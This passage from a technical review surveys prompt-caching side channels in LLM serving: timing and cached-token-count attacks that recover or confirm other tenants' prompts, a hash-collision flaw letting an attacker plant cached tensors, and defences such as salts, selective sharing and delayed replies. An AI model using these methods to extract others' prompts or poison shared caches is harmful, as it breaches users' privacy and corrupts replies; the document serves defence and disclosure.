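| Continuous | 58.4% | 69.9% | About 90 |

Intermittent traffic hid the signal better than constant traffic, probably because the load often changed between the two halves of a pair. The effect also appeared on a server with two GPUs. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

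Needing a thousand pairs for each guess would make recovering a long prompt impractical, especially since the attacker's own requests fill the cache. That number is for telling a cached prompt from an uncached one. A token-by-token attack must detect one more cached token, which would be harder.

Other researchers report much better results. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the average success rate of the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* as 89%. Gu and colleagues thought that attack unlikely to work in practice, because the researchers had run it locally, without network delays, and had known what kinds of prompts to expect. Those researchers could also clear the cache between measurements, so the attacker's own earlier requests did not affect later ones.

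| Study | Server | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* | Local, no network delay | Time to first token | 89% success |
| Wu and colleagues | One GPU, simulated users | Order of replies | 95–99% of prompts, some only in part |
| Gu and colleagues | 17 commercial services | Time to first token | Sharing found at seven, no prompts recovered |
| Abu Bakar | Small live server, real users and added traffic | Time for a one-token reply | Close to guessing under some loads |
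| Sun and colleagues | Commercial routes in 2026 | Count of cached tokens | Eight positions of a planted text recovered |

These results are compatible because they concern different signals and loads. Abu Bakar's finding applies to attackers who measure response times. It is less relevant to PromptPeek, which reads the order of replies and fills the queue on purpose, so a full queue doesn't spoil its signal. PromptPeek is weaker on a busy server because the cache evicts the tensors too soon.

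Recovering a stranger's free-form prompt from a large commercial service by timing alone looks impractical on this evidence. Checking for a short list of known documents or account numbers is much more realistic wherever customers share a cache. Abu Bakar warns against relying on heavy traffic as a defence, since an attacker can wait for a quiet hour, and an operator who deliberately slows the server slows it for everyone.

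### Counts of cached tokens

The cached-token counts that many providers report make the stopwatch unnecessary, and they are exact however busy the server is.

Sun and colleagues built a test on these counts that needs four requests from two accounts, Alice and Bob. Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same one, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated prompt. If the cache leaks between them, the reported counts are zero, positive, positive and zero, in that order. The third request confirms that the server was still storing the prompt, and the fourth shows that Bob's count isn't positive for everything he sends. If Bob's first count is zero and Alice's repeat is positive, the test has found no leak on that route.

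The team applied this to gateways, which give each customer a key but often forward all requests to the model provider with one key of their own, so the provider treats everybody behind the gateway as a single customer. None of the five open-source gateways they ran gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When customers shared a provider account, all five leaked cache information between them, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On OpenRouter, the team tested 28 models that made up about 80% of the eligible traffic and found cache reads between accounts on 12 of them, which carried about a third of it.

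On one commercial route they also recovered a planted text, eight consecutive tokens long, without access to the account that had sent it. The text carried only 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing one of four options eight times. Guessing it one position at a time takes at most 32 guesses, compared with 65,536 for guessing the whole text at once. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can work, but on a much easier target than an ordinary sentence.

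A gateway can't always separate its customers' caches by using more provider accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers buy extra organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace when customers buy directly, with a limit of 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with 101 customers would have to put at least two of them in the same workspace.

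Hiding the count of cached tokens would help only a little, because if cached tokens are cheaper, an attacker could still infer the count from the price of a request. Customers also use the count to check their bills. Rounding it to large blocks would at least make it harder to confirm tokens one by one.

### Separate caches and what they cost

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. The server must then process and store the same prompt beginning once for each customer. Gu and colleagues expected the loss of efficiency to be modest, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. That is true of free conversation, but not of an application that puts the same long instructions before every question.

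Chu and colleagues measured how much cache reuse came from other users in three collections of prompts. In a collection of multi-turn chats, users reused 31% from their own earlier prompts and 9% from other users' prompts. In a collection of varied tasks, they reused nothing from their own prompts and 63% from other users'. Giving each user a separate cache would therefore reduce reuse much less for the chats than for the varied tasks.

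The measured slowdowns vary accordingly. All the figures below compare the time to the first token with that of a fully shared cache.

| Defence | Model | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.3–8.9% |
| Separate caches | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.3–38.9% |
| Separate caches, multi-turn chats | Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 50% |
| Selective sharing, same chats | Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 12% |
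| Separate caches, multi-turn chats | DeepSeek-R1 | 118% |
| Selective sharing, same chats | DeepSeek-R1 | 34% |

These figures come from Chu and colleagues, who designed the selective system. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) also found a substantial overhead, about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, but they too were promoting an alternative.

### Salts in the hash chain

An operator can separate tenants without running separate caches by adding a salt to the first hash in the chain:

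h(0) = H(salt, block 0)

Every later hash depends on the first, so the hashes of two tenants with different salts never match, even if their prompts are identical. vLLM supports this through its cache_salt setting. Addagada's design, KVGov, derives each tenant's salt from the tenant's identity and a secret key using HMAC, the keyed hash that also protects identifiers in logs.

Calculating the salt takes about 1.3 microseconds, which is negligible. The main drawback is the same loss of sharing as with separate caches. Addagada reports that attacks succeeded in 100% of simulated trials without the salt and 0% with it, but acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The case for salts rests on the mathematics of hashing, which is sound. The practical risk is a mistake in the surrounding software. If tenants can choose their own salt, one tenant can enter another's, so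 the server has to set it from the logged-in account. Sun and colleagues found the same danger in chains of gateways, where an inner gateway can overwrite the identity that an outer one added.

To keep some of the sharing, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where private text begins. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the server would process eight blocks again instead of 133 and keep an estimated 93% of the saving. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate drops to 63%. vLLM's setting salts the whole chain, so the proposal would require changing vLLM. Sun and colleagues estimated from 5,713 replayed requests that a similar split would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%. Neither study measured the effect on a live service.

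The split leaves the shared part open to timing tests, which is harmless only if that part is public. If it contains a company's secret instructions, a competitor could still check whether a leaked copy of them is accurate.

Customers can protect themselves in a similar way by starting their prompts with a long, secret random string. As long as the string stays the same, they can still reuse their own cached prompts, but nobody else can send a prompt that begins the same way. Any text the gateway or provider inserts before the string remains shared.

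A salt separates tenants only if different inputs produce different hashes. Until version 0.7.2, released in early 2025, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is meant for speed, not security. From Python 3.12, the calculation also started from a predictable value. An attacker who knew a prompt other people were using could therefore look for a different text with the same hash and send it first. The server would then reuse the attacker's cached tensors, and the model would answer the victim as if it had read the attacker's text.

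The flaw, CVE-2025-25183, threatened the accuracy of replies more than the secrecy of prompts, because the attacker had to know the prompt already. vLLM's developers fixed it by making the starting value unpredictable.

### Selective sharing and delayed replies

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV system shares only the cache blocks that look harmless. Each new block starts as private while software checks it in the background, first with patterns for things like email addresses, then with a small language model, and in fewer than 8% of requests with the large model that runs the service. If a block passes, other tenants can use it. SafeKV handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as separate caches did.

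The savings depend on a detector, which has the same weaknesses as redaction software. The patterns alone were right in under 40% of cases. The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary personal data, but only about half the time when the meaning depended on a longer conversation. Chu and colleagues report that in more than 94% of test periods an attacker couldn't reliably read the timing signal, so a few per cent still leaked.

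As a backstop, SafeKV tracks how many different users reuse each block and makes a block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. However, the paper describes the warning sign as an unusually high ratio of users to uses in one passage and an unusually low ratio in another. The difference matters because an attacker with one account produces a low ratio, while an attacker with many accounts produces a high one.

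*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes another form of selective isolation. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, instead keeps the whole cache shared and delays replies so that a cached prompt appears as slow as an uncached one. The GPU still skips the cached work and can serve other customers during the delay, and Mirage handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as isolation did.

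Delaying every reply would remove the speed benefit of caching, so Mirage delays replies only after signs of an attack. An attacker guessing a secret has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, and Mirage counts them. A provider could look for the same pattern in its logs without keeping any text, because the chained block hashes show which requests share a beginning. But popular public instructions also have thousands of different continuations, so the system still needs a way to identify sensitive beginnings.

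Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of guessing. But it allows some undelayed attempts before it reacts, enough to check one account number. It also doesn't hide counts of cached tokens, so an operator who delays replies but still reports that 2,000 tokens came from the cache reveals the cache hit.

### Cached tensors under zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't switch prompt caching off. As of late November 2026, OpenAI can still keep encrypted tensors for up to 24 hours. For GPT-5.5, a request to keep the cache only in memory returns an error. For GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can set a minimum cache lifetime, but this doesn't shorten the 24-hour maximum.

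The model calculates tensors from the text in a predictable way, so a thief who had both the unencrypted tensors and the model could calculate the tensors for each possible first token, find the match, and go on to the second. This is the same token-by-token search, but with no noise and no limit on attempts, so encrypting the tensors is important. Encryption doesn't protect against attacks that use timing or cached-token counts, because the server decrypts the tensors when a matching prompt arrives.

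Longer storage also gives an attacker more time to test guesses. Chu and colleagues listed OpenAI's cache lifetime as five to ten minutes in 2025. If a cache lasts a day, the attacker can send guesses slowly enough to look like an ordinary customer.

OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation that buys from it directly, so only colleagues could run such a test. A company that buys through a gateway may share a cache with the gateway's other customers, even if both the gateway and the provider promise zero retention. It can check by opening two accounts with the gateway and running the four-request test on a random prompt. It would need to repeat the test for each model it uses, because results on OpenRouter differed between models.
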